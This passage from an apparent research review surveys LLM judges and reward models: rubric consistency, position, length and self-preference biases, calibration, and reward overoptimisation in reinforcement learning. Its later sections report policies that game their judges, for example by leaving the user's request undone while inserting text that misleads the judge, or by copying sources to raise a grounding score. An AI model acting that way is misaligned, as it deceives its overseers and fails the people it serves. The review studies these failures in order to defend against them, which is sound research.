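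When the judges had to give a verdict on each rule before the overall verdict, the overall verdict almost always matched the individual ones. The judges can therefore combine verdicts correctly, and the inconsistency comes from interpreting each rule differently when it is presented with other rules. Requiring a verdict on each rule reduced inconsistency for three judges and increased it for two.

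Training worked better. Liao and colleagues used GRPO to train Gemma-4-31B, rewarding each verdict on the full set of rules according to how likely it was to match the untrained model's verdicts on the individual rules. On new conversations, the inconsistency rate fell from 0.709 to 0.375. Training changed 36.4% of the model's verdicts on the full set but only 3.7% of those on individual rules.

### Why consistency does not show which verdict is right

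Liao and colleagues trained the judge so that its verdicts on the full set of criteria would match its verdicts on each criterion separately, but they call training in the opposite direction "equally valid". Their measure compares the judge only with itself, so a judge that never found a violation would count as perfectly consistent even though it would be useless.

A judge's verdicts on separate rules can be wrong when its verdict on the full set is right. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2% of separate calls, and these errors are independent. With 57 rules, it raises at least one false alarm in 1 − 0.98⁵⁷ = 68% of harmless cases. If it then correctly finds no violation when it checks all the rules together, the measure counts the case as inconsistent, and training would push the correct verdict towards the false alarm.

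The surrounding rules can also change what a rule reasonably requires. A long answer may break "Be concise and conversational" when that rule stands alone, but not when another rule requires thoroughness. Liao and colleagues note that courts read statutes in a similar way, although the law usually states which provision takes precedence. It is harder to see why a rule about warmth should weaken one about preventing harm. A developer would need people to label violations with the full set of rules in mind to settle which mode is right, and the study has no such labels. It also did not test whether a more consistent judge trains a better policy.

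### Inspecting and correcting a rubric

Rubrics make some mistakes easy to find. Jiang and colleagues describe a question about the difference between birding and bird watching, for which RIFL generated criteria such as conciseness, clear organisation and a neutral tone. An inaccurate answer met most of them and won, even though the judge had separately marked it as inaccurate. Because a rubric lists its criteria, unlike a scalar reward model, a developer can see the cause and give accuracy more weight without retraining anything.

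Liao and colleagues provide evidence that editing the criteria can make a judge more reliable. They kept the judge fixed and had a language model rewrite the 57 rules to make them less ambiguous. The two best versions both added rules about which rules take precedence. These versions made 17.8% and 21.4% of new cases consistent, while 4.0% became inconsistent.

The two datasets in *Rubrics as Rewards* contain about 300,000 criteria, so reading every rubric would be difficult. One question about the solubility of boric acid mentions "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers". Its rubric repeats the word and treats explaining it as important.

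### Missing criteria

When a judge scores an answer by a rubric, qualities that the rubric omits don't affect the score. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% went to criteria that check correctness or penalise unwanted content. They point out that a writer can list the facts an answer should include, but not every way it could mislead. Training on such rubrics did not stop the policy from reward hacking.

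Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that criteria a model writes from memory tend to cover general qualities such as clarity and miss the facts that matter for a particular task. Their method has a model search for evidence before writing the rubric. *MetaRubric* (2026) instead revises the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors. However, *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a new rubric for the same task can contain different requirements, so an answer's score can change even if the judge applies every criterion perfectly.

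### Doubtful weights and indivisible qualities

Weighting criteria by importance has shown little benefit so far. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. There may be no correct set of weights. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests that the same annotator may weigh conflicting criteria differently on different occasions.

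A weighted average also lets an answer make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. One medical rubric from Gunjal and colleagues concerns how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because rapid correction can cause harm. An answer that interprets the patient's data, applies the formula and recommends the full 780 could score 2.0/5.3 = 0.38, while one that gives only the safe dose would score at most 1.9/5.3 = 0.36.

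*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes an alternative that gives credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them. If the first three criteria in the cat example formed such a group, the entanglement answer would get no credit for its fuller description.

Some qualities may not divide into criteria. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, judges placed six writers' essays within 0.04 of one another, whether they used a rubric with 26 levels, only a key or no guidance, though the essays may have been equally good. Implicit aggregation makes it easier for the judge to consider such qualities because it rates the answer as a whole, which may be why it worked better than the fixed formula for Gunjal and colleagues. But the developer then gets a single rating again, with no record of which criteria produced it and no weights to correct.

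## Which biases do trained judges have, and can training remove them?

Even when a judge has a rubric, its verdict can depend on irrelevant features, such as which answer comes first or which model wrote it. To measure such a bias, researchers change that one feature without changing the quality of the answers, and check whether the verdict changes.

### Position

Position bias is the easiest to measure, because swapping two answers changes neither of them. Papers report it in two ways. Let f be the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first answer in both orders, and s the share in which it picks the second answer in both orders. The flip rate, f + s, is the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the answers are swapped. The lean, (f − s)/2, is how far the first position's share of wins lies above 50%. A judge that chooses at random each time has a flip rate of 50% and a lean of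 zero, so a small lean doesn't show that the verdicts are stable.

Both figures are still large for many recent models. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found flip rates from 24% for GPT-OSS-120B to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1 among four judges choosing between two summaries. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured rates of 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% for the older Llama 3 8B on other answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports leans from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3-8B. If ties are ignored, a lean of 0.192 means that at least 38% of Qwen's verdicts changed with the order.

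The same judge can favour the first answer on one task and the second on another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, 83% of its verdicts that depended on answer order went to the second. A correction fitted on one task could therefore make the judge's verdicts worse on another. Pan and colleagues report that the bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality, which is common in reinforcement learning because one policy writes all of them.

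A judge trained from a general model starts with that model's position bias. Training on both orders of the responses, as in J1, reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Scalar reward models avoid this problem, but *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found a related bias in all five that it tested. When a question listed several options, the models' preference for the correct one varied by 2% to 28% depending on its place in the list.

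### Length and style

Length bias is harder to test because longer answers are often better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated length from quality using two sets of answer pairs. In the first set, the longer answer added only filler, and in the second, the shorter answer was cut off. All five judges preferred the complete answer to the truncated one in at least 88% of cases. Most also preferred longer answers in general, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards concise ones.

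Fein and colleagues tested five trained judges on school mathematics. For each problem they collected a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length, and a padded version of the correct answer that was nearly three times as long. An unbiased judge would choose the correct answer equally often whether or not it was padded. An older judge built on DeBERTa chose it more often when it was padded. Several newer judges chose it less often, although their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length. These judges had overcorrected, and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a long correct one. All five judges also penalised hedging. When a correct answer opened with "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

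*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to lists, jargon, vagueness and flattery. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites cancels most side effects of rewriting. People judged 100 pairs per feature, which matters because preferring a feature is not always a fault. The judges chose the answer with a list in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked lists too, and scalar judges disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed in more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness.

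The training data explain part of this. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork dataset, which all four of their scalar judges were trained on. When only one answer contained a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. If a judge can't tell which answer is better, it minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss by giving the one with the list a bonus of log(0.655/0.345) = 0.64. Answers with jargon won only 54.4% of the time, which justifies a bonus of 0.18. But the judges learned stronger preferences than the labels justified. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the judges' choices and −0.12 with people's.

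Judges can also learn to favour or penalise a particular model's style. Fein and colleagues measured how much more likely a text was under one language model than under the others, and correlated this with the judge's score. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but each judge had some between 0.2 and 0.4.

### Self-preference

A judge that often picks its own answers may write better ones, so tests of self-preference need a baseline. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares a judge's ranking of its own answer with the rankings that other judges give the same answer. On medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. Hiding the models' names does not solve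 this, since the effect was about 8% weaker when the names were shown.

Rubrics don't remove a judge's bias toward its own answers, according to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The bias was stronger when the judge recognised the answers as its own.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. Its judges rated selections instead of written answers, so writing style could not influence them. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made the selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, whoever had made it. These results are consistent with the other studies if the judges in those studies were responding mainly to a familiar style.

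The preference extends to related models. *Preference Leakage* (2025) tested judges on models trained with data from a model related to the judge. Its measure of bias averaged 19.3% when the related model was derived from the judge, and 8.9% when the two only belonged to the same series. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites further evidence of this preference.

### How a judge comes to favour its teacher

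A judge such as Prometheus learns to imitate a teacher model. If the teacher prefers its own answers, its labels favour them and its written assessments praise their typical qualities, and the judge (also called the student or proxy judge) learns to do the same. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) call this "teacher preference bias" in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*.

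Researchers trained one copy of Mistral-7B on about 3,400 comparisons assessed by GPT-4, and a second copy on the same comparisons assessed by GPT-3.5. They then tested both judges on pairs in which GPT-4 had written one of the answers. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 62.8% of pairs, the judge trained on GPT-3.5's assessments in 66.5%, and the judge trained on GPT-4's assessments in 75.3%. The human figure may be slightly low because ties are counted as losses, but this doesn't affect the gap between the two judges.

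A second test used pairs in which one answer was a deliberately bad one written by GPT-4. The judge trained on GPT-4's outputs was right on 18.2% of them, and the judge trained on GPT-3.5's outputs on 26.9%. When Liu and colleagues kept only the training pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had chosen the same winner, the figures were 18.0% and 23.0%. The labels were now identical, so the remaining gap must come from the written assessments.

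Their correction, AGDe-Judge, uses a cheaper assistant model without the teacher's bias:

1. The assistant labels the same pairs. A separate model learns from those on which assistant and teacher agree, using DPO, and then estimates how much better the winner is in every pair. Pairs with a small estimated margin are dropped.
2. The assistant lists serious flaws in both answers and rewrites the teacher's assessment to take them into account.
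3. The judge is fine-tuned on the corrected data.

The table shows the results in percent, with GPT-3.5 as the assistant. Weight merging averages the parameters of the two judges.

| Judge | Chooses GPT-4's answer | Accuracy when GPT-4's answer is bad | Accuracy on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Mistral-7B | – | 32.2 | 57.1 |
| Taught by GPT-3.5 | 66.5 | 26.9 | 69.5 |
| Taught by GPT-4 | 75.3 | 18.2 | 70.0 |
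| Weight merging | 73.2 | 29.3 | 71.0 |
| AGDe-Judge | 68.7 | 39.1 | 71.5 |

AGDe-Judge removed about half of the excess preference for GPT-4 and kept the benefit of learning from GPT-4. Rewriting the assessments alone raised accuracy on the bad answers to 33.5%, and filtering the pairs alone raised it to 27.4%. The result depends heavily on the filter's margin, with accuracy reaching 39.1% at a margin of 5 but only 27.7% at 0 and 23.9% at 10. Even the best figure is below the 50% expected from guessing, so the judge still misjudged well-written bad answers more often than not.

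### Correcting the training pairs

Swapping the order of the answers works against position bias because a developer knows exactly what to change. The simplest equivalent for length bias is to balance the data so that long and short answers win equally often. This removes the average advantage of length, but long answers may still win too often on some kinds of question and too rarely on others. Curation can also overcorrect, as it did for some of the judges that Fein and colleagues tested.

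Training on counterfactual pairs teaches judges the distinction more directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a certain feature, such as jargon, and added it to the losing answer, so the judges saw examples in which jargon loses. After fine-tuning, disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The judges had already liked lists as much as people did and flattery less, so training against these features moved them away from people's preferences.

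This method needs a list of biases in advance. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, avoid that by changing the qualities that should matter. Their method, Crome, has a language model improve or damage one quality of an answer, such as its accuracy. The judge learns to prefer the better version. Crome also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question. If the two answers about Schrödinger's cat appear under a question about baking bread, both are useless, and any difference in score must come from something irrelevant. For these pairs the loss is

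loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is the gap between the two scores. It is lowest at Δ = 0, so training pulls the scores together.

Crome raised a 9-billion-parameter scalar judge's accuracy on RewardBench from 79.1% to 85.5%, compared with 83.5% for an earlier augmentation method, RRM. But it scored lower than RRM on difficult chat, at 65.8% against 69.2%. Paraphrases, odd punctuation and irrelevant text still lowered the accuracy of a pairwise version by 19.8%, only slightly less than the 21.5% for RRM.

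A developer can also correct a finished judge. Fein and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for concise correct answers from the average for padded ones. Scaled to length one, the difference is a direction p that represents length. They then removed this direction from each answer's hidden state h before computing the score:

h′ = h − (pᵀh) p

When the corrected judges chose the best of 64 answers to the same question, the average correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method also reduced position bias in three of the judges and the penalty for hedging in all five. It failed for flattery, because removing the direction that represents agreement with the user also lowered the scores of answers that correctly agreed with the user.

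### Why removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Suppose a judge's score rises by 0.5 for each standard deviation of length and by 0.3 for each standard deviation of confidence. Longer answers contain more caveats, so length and confidence have a correlation of −0.6. In a simple linear model, the total pressure on a policy to sound more confident is 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0, because the reward for length indirectly rewards caveats. If the developer removes the reward for length, the pressure rises to 0.3 and the policy becomes more confident, even though the judge's reward for confidence has not changed.

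Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) produced this effect in *Reward Bias Substitution* when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with a Skywork judge and subtracted a penalty for every token. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Neither changed in training without the penalty. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that and length would have considered the correction a success.

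A correction can fail even for the feature it targets. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method for removing the overall correlation between score and length. On chat prompts, it lowered the average correlation across five judges from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the judges now gave higher scores to shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before. The correlation within each prompt is the one that matters for best-of-n selection and GRPO.

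Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a bias that has been removed from one that has moved to another feature, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. This is because the outcome depends on which answers the policy later writes. They recommend using the corrected judge to select answers or train a policy, then measuring other features of the resulting answers, including at least length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to rule out a displaced bias.

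### Consistency is not accuracy

A judge without position bias can still be a poor judge, for instance if it always picks the longer answer. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) measured consistency and accuracy separately in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They had two sizes of Gemma 4 compare 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated for quality. They counted a pair as unresolved if the judge declared a tie or changed its choice when the order of the arguments changed.

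The larger judge, with 31 billion parameters, left 10.7% of pairs unresolved, and the smaller one, with about 4 billion, left 33.5%. On the pairs they resolved, they agreed with people almost equally often, 80.4% and 78.5% of the time. Both-order accuracy would hide this similarity because it multiplies the share of pairs a judge resolves by its rate of agreement on those pairs, giving 0.893 × 0.804 = 72% for the larger judge and 0.665 × 0.785 = 52% for the smaller. The 20-point gap comes almost entirely from the difference in consistency. Comparing agreement on resolved pairs is slightly unfair to the larger judge, because it probably resolved more of the close pairs, on which both judges did little better than chance.

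The smaller model then learned to argue about moral dilemmas, with its own verdicts on its arguments as the reward. After this training, swapping the options changed its answers to difficult moral questions in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It also became less consistent as a judge of arguments, leaving 47.3% of pairs unresolved, and did not become more accurate.

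### Calibration

Some judges give a probability with each verdict. Such a judge is calibrated if the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. To check this, researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Here is an example with 200 verdicts:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
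| 60% | 50 | 29 | 58% | 2 points |
| 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts: 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.105. This judge is overconfident, especially when it is most certain.

A judge can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't separate safe verdicts from doubtful ones. The judge in the table is right in 144 of 200 cases, so if it reported 72% confidence every time, its ECE would be zero. The Brier score accounts for both calibration and this separation. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. The judge scores 0.207, and a constant 72% would score 0.202. Correcting the judge's confidence levels to 58%, 70% and 80% would lower its score to 0.193 without changing any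 verdicts.

### Calibrated Decision Rewards

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used such probabilities to train a policy. Their judge is a 27-billion-parameter language model with an added output layer that gives a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question. It reads a mathematics problem and a solution, but not the reference answer, and estimates the probability p that the final answer is correct. It writes no text. The reward takes three steps:

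1. The judge answers with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders, and the two probabilities are averaged.
2. A formula corrects the average: r = σ(a · log(p/(1 − p)) + b). Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a = 1.036 and b = −0.556 on 1,024 labelled solutions by other models. A raw probability of 0.80 becomes 0.71.
3. GRPO uses r as the reward, with a and b fixed throughout training.

Qwen3-1.7B was trained on 5,584 problems with four different rewards and tested on 500 others. The ordinary judge in the table uses the same base model and correction, but takes its probability from the next token instead of the added layer.

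| Reward | Accuracy after training (%) | ECE during training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2 | – |
| Random | 72.8 | – |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5 | 0.141 |
| Calibrated Decision Rewards | 76.8 | 0.074 |
| Reference answers | 76.9 | – |

Rewards from the judge worked as well as rewards from the reference answers, and the random reward shows that training alone didn't produce the gain. It is less clear that better calibration produced it. The judge's lead of 1.3 points over the ordinary judge is within the noise, since each reward had only one training run. A better judge could also make little difference in the 57% of GRPO groups whose eight answers were all right or all wrong.

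The judge stayed calibrated as the policy's answers changed, but not on harder problems. On 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. Training on these problems gave 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for the reference answers, though this gap is also within the noise. The judge was also overconfident on code, where only 74% of answers with a raw probability above 0.9 were correct. Refitting the formula on 100 labelled code answers lowered the expected calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090.

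Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built their judge. The judge is about 16 times the size of the policy, so a strong model may simply have taught a weak one. The two researchers trained only on mathematics, where reference answers exist, so the method is untested as a training reward on open-ended tasks, which need a judge most. A judge that is calibrated on ordinary answers may still score unusual ones badly, and even trivial inputs can fool some judges.

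## What happens when a model is trained to please the judge?

Benchmarks test a judge on answers that nobody wrote to exploit it. Reinforcement learning is a harder test, because it changes the policy's answers in whatever direction raises the judge's score. If the judge overrates some kind of answer, training makes that kind more common.

### Why optimisation finds errors that a test set misses

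Suppose a judge gives 1 answer in 1,000 an undeserved reward of 1 and every other answer 0. A test set of 500 random answers has a 61% chance of containing no overrated answers. Even if it contains one, the judge's measured accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points.

Training can turn this rare error into the policy's normal behaviour. The policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With β = 0.1, the factor for an overrated answer is exp(10), or about 22,000, and the share of such answers rises from 0.1% to 96%. With β = 0.2, the share rises only to 13%. But the stronger penalty would equally hold back a rare kind of answer that deserved the same reward, because the penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved from its starting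 point.

Real training stops short of this optimum, and it can reinforce only answers that the policy writes. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) found that the first loophole a policy exploits depends on how often the policy produces the pattern and how often the judge accepts it. In its setup, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and that the judge accepts 10% of the time earns about one undeserved reward per training step. That adds up to about 300 over 300 steps, roughly the number a policy had received by the time it exploited a judge engineered for the test. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't measure how often the policy produces each pattern, so it can't show which loophole the policy will exploit first.

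Some judge errors also spread further than others. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used 814 training runs to teach models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or abstain. When a judge rewarded a single wrong answer, the policy memorised it for that question only, but errors about a whole kind of question carried over to new questions of that kind. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the policy trained with it refused to answer 98% of new questions about such capitals. This loss did not show in the policy's overall accuracy or abstention rate.

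### The first measured curves

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to rate every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a scalar reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by this reference judge. They then optimised policies against the smaller judges and scored the answers with both the smaller judges and the reference judge.

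The trained judge's score kept rising, while the reference judge's score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the reference score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n selection, the gain over the starting policy was

gain(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β (unrelated to the KL penalty) measures how quickly the judge's errors catch up. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. At d = 4, the answers are no better than at the start. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d:

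gain(d) = d(α − β log d)

This curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The two distances are not comparable because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same improvement.

Policies trained against larger judges reached higher peak reference scores. A KL penalty did not measurably raise this peak, so it worked much like stopping early. Stopping at the peak would be a good defence, but finding it requires a better judge than the one used in training. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studies the same problem in software that plans a robot's movements using a reward learned from human preferences.

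### Reasoning judges and a misled reference

The judges in that study were scalar models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with generative judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its scores to train judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

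The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges, which had up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning and scores, a form of distillation. They were then trained with GRPO to predict the reference score, with a reward of 1 − (error)²/81, so a score off by 3 still received a reward of 0.89. This second stage mainly taught them to finish their output in the right format.

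Liu and colleagues then used each judge to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for up to 1,200 steps. Most of the policies received nearly the highest possible score from the judge that trained them, but the reference judge's scores on 1,000 held-out prompts did not follow the same pattern. The table shows each judge's agreement with the reference judge, measured as Krippendorff's alpha times 100, and the outcome for the policies it trained.

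| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then collapse |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rise, then collapse |
| 4B, distilled reasoning | 85.9 | Rise to a very high level |
| 8B, distilled reasoning | 89.3 | Rise to a very high level |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, medium length | 86.0 | Lower on average than with full-length reasoning |
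| 8B, distilled reasoning, short | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking than with medium length |
| 4B, reasoning learned by GRPO only | 85.1 | Similar reward hacking to the non-reasoning judges |
| 8B, reasoning learned by GRPO only | 86.0 | Similar reward hacking to the non-reasoning judges |

Larger non-reasoning judges delayed reward hacking and gave higher peaks, as in 2022, but every policy trained with one had collapsed by the end. Liu and colleagues tried KL penalties with weights from 0.001 to 0.1 on the Llama policy, and none prevented the collapse. Rubrics that the reference judge wrote for each prompt didn't prevent it either, although they raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement above that of every reasoning judge.

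Agreement with the reference judge did not predict these outcomes. Three of the reasoning judges had agreement of about 86, but the policies trained with one got very high scores from the reference judge, those trained with another got moderate scores, and the third judge led to reward hacking. Even with distillation, policies trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge deteriorated, though less severely than those trained with the non-reasoning judge of that size.

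High reference scores do not show that distilled reasoning judges solve the problem. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. All of them used the same strategy of leaving the user's request undone and including text that misled the judge about what deserved a high score. The policy's reference score had climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then risen sharply, probably when training first produced this strategy.

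The reference judge already had instructions to give very low scores to answers written to manipulate it. The strategy still worked after Liu and colleagues rewrote those instructions to describe it. It also worked on a different judge and task in Arena-Hard, which uses GPT-4.1 to compare a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing questions, between Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%, but only 39.1% on the harder technical questions.

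A policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge did even better, scoring 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical questions, where o3 scored 86.8%. This policy also relied on misleading text. GPT-4.1 tended to treat requirements the policy had invented as the user's own. Training with this judge took about six times as long because the judge had to compare each answer with every other answer to the same prompt.

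Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the reference judge's reasoning is essential, and suggest that detailed supervision of the reasoning process matters more than supervision of the verdict. But the results could also arise because a judge that imitates the reference judge's reasoning probably picks up its blind spots, so a policy that exploits them scores well with both judges. A judge trained without distillation has different blind spots, and the reference judge can detect when a policy exploits those. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the same model supplied the reasoning for training and scored the final policies, and no people rated the answers. R-Align's trained policies also improved mainly on chat tests scored by language models, so someone would need to read their answers to rule out a similar effect.

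### Penalties and lost abilities

The obvious response to a known reward exploit is to penalise the behaviour. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) tested this on models that answer questions from retrieved documents. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a checker found supported by the documents. A four-sentence answer with one unsupported sentence scores 0.75. The policy could raise that score to 1 by deleting the sentence or replacing it with one copied from a document, and neither change requires it to understand anything better.

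The policies learned to copy. A penalty on copying made the model decline most questions. A KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and less informative. Lamparth and colleagues had similarly found that penalising length shifted the problem to other behaviours.

The paper's own method gives credit to a sentence only if the documents support it, the policy did not copy it, and it adds something to the question. It also compares each sentence with all the sentences sampled for that question, so a good sentence doesn't earn credit for a bad one in the same answer. Two language models that compared whole answers rated this policy about as good as the untrained model and better than every other trained policy. The other methods all raised the reward, but none produced answers that the two models preferred to the untrained model's.

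A policy can also lose abilities that the judge doesn't reward. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) built a model for English and eight Indian languages, described in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*. In an experiment separate from the released version, they trained it against their own generative judge, a 26-billion-parameter model that beat a 235-billion-parameter model on RM-Bench. The policy improved at what the judge rewarded but lost other capabilities. A further distillation stage restored 81% of what it had lost and kept most of the gains.

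The problem can also occur without a learned judge. Raj and colleagues trained the released model on tasks with answers that a program can check. On a reading test in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. Every reward may have been correct by its own rule, but the rules did not require an answer in the language of the question.

### Using several judges

If three judges each accept a certain kind of bad answer 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three accept it only 0.1% of the time. A developer can therefore train several judges and give the policy the lowest of their scores, or reduce the reward when the judges disagree. Disagreement is a sign that an answer is unlike the training data.

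Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models outperformed single ones. The improvement was larger when the members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Some reward hacking remained even then, because all the members made similar errors.

An ensemble of judges can detect only errors on which its members differ, and this limit is serious in practice. The Skywork team found that most of the leading judges on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data, so combining them may add little independence. The misleading policy that Liu and colleagues trained got high scores from a Qwen judge, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so taking the lowest of the three scores would probably not have stopped it.

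### Searching for a judge's errors before training

A developer can also look for the judge's errors before a policy finds them. In REFORM, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the judge's own scores to guide the search:

1. Take the 5% of training pairs that the judge finds easiest, those with the lowest Bradley-Terry loss. Earlier work suggests that such pairs influence training most.
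2. Have a policy trained on the preferences write a new good answer. At each token, choose from its most likely options the one that most lowers the judge's score, while keeping the text fluent.
3. Have a second policy, trained on reversed labels, write a new bad answer in the same way, but choose tokens that raise the score.
4. Keep the new answers that the judge ranks wrongly against the original pair, label them correctly and retrain the judge.

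Pathmanathan and Huang tested this on two datasets about helpful and harmless answers. They altered the test answers by adding padding, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases or misspelling them. On average, these changes lowered accuracy less for the retrained judges than for ordinary judges, although capitalisation lowered it slightly more. The method enlarged the training data by 10%, while RRM, the augmentation method that Crome was compared with, made it eight times as large.

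Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs per dataset, the drops amount to 3 and 9 pairs, so they may be noise. Gemini also rated answers from policies trained with the new judge as slightly less harmful.

Unlike most corrections for length or style, REFORM doesn't need a list of biases in advance, but it assumes that the labels of the generated answers are known. An answer from the good policy counts as good even though the search chose its words to lower the judge's score, and some of these answers may deserve their low scores. Language models checked samples of the answers, and Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that in practice people could label them. They also acknowledge that the search can't cover every failure. It changes answers one token at a time and stays close to what the two policies would normally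 write, so it seems unlikely to find a strategy like the one in Liu's experiment, which took hundreds of training steps to appear.

### Updating the reward during training

The alternative is to correct the judge's errors as the policy starts to exploit them. Stiennon and colleagues retrained their reward model on new comparisons in each round, and the RM-NLHF team also had to keep updating its model of human rationales.

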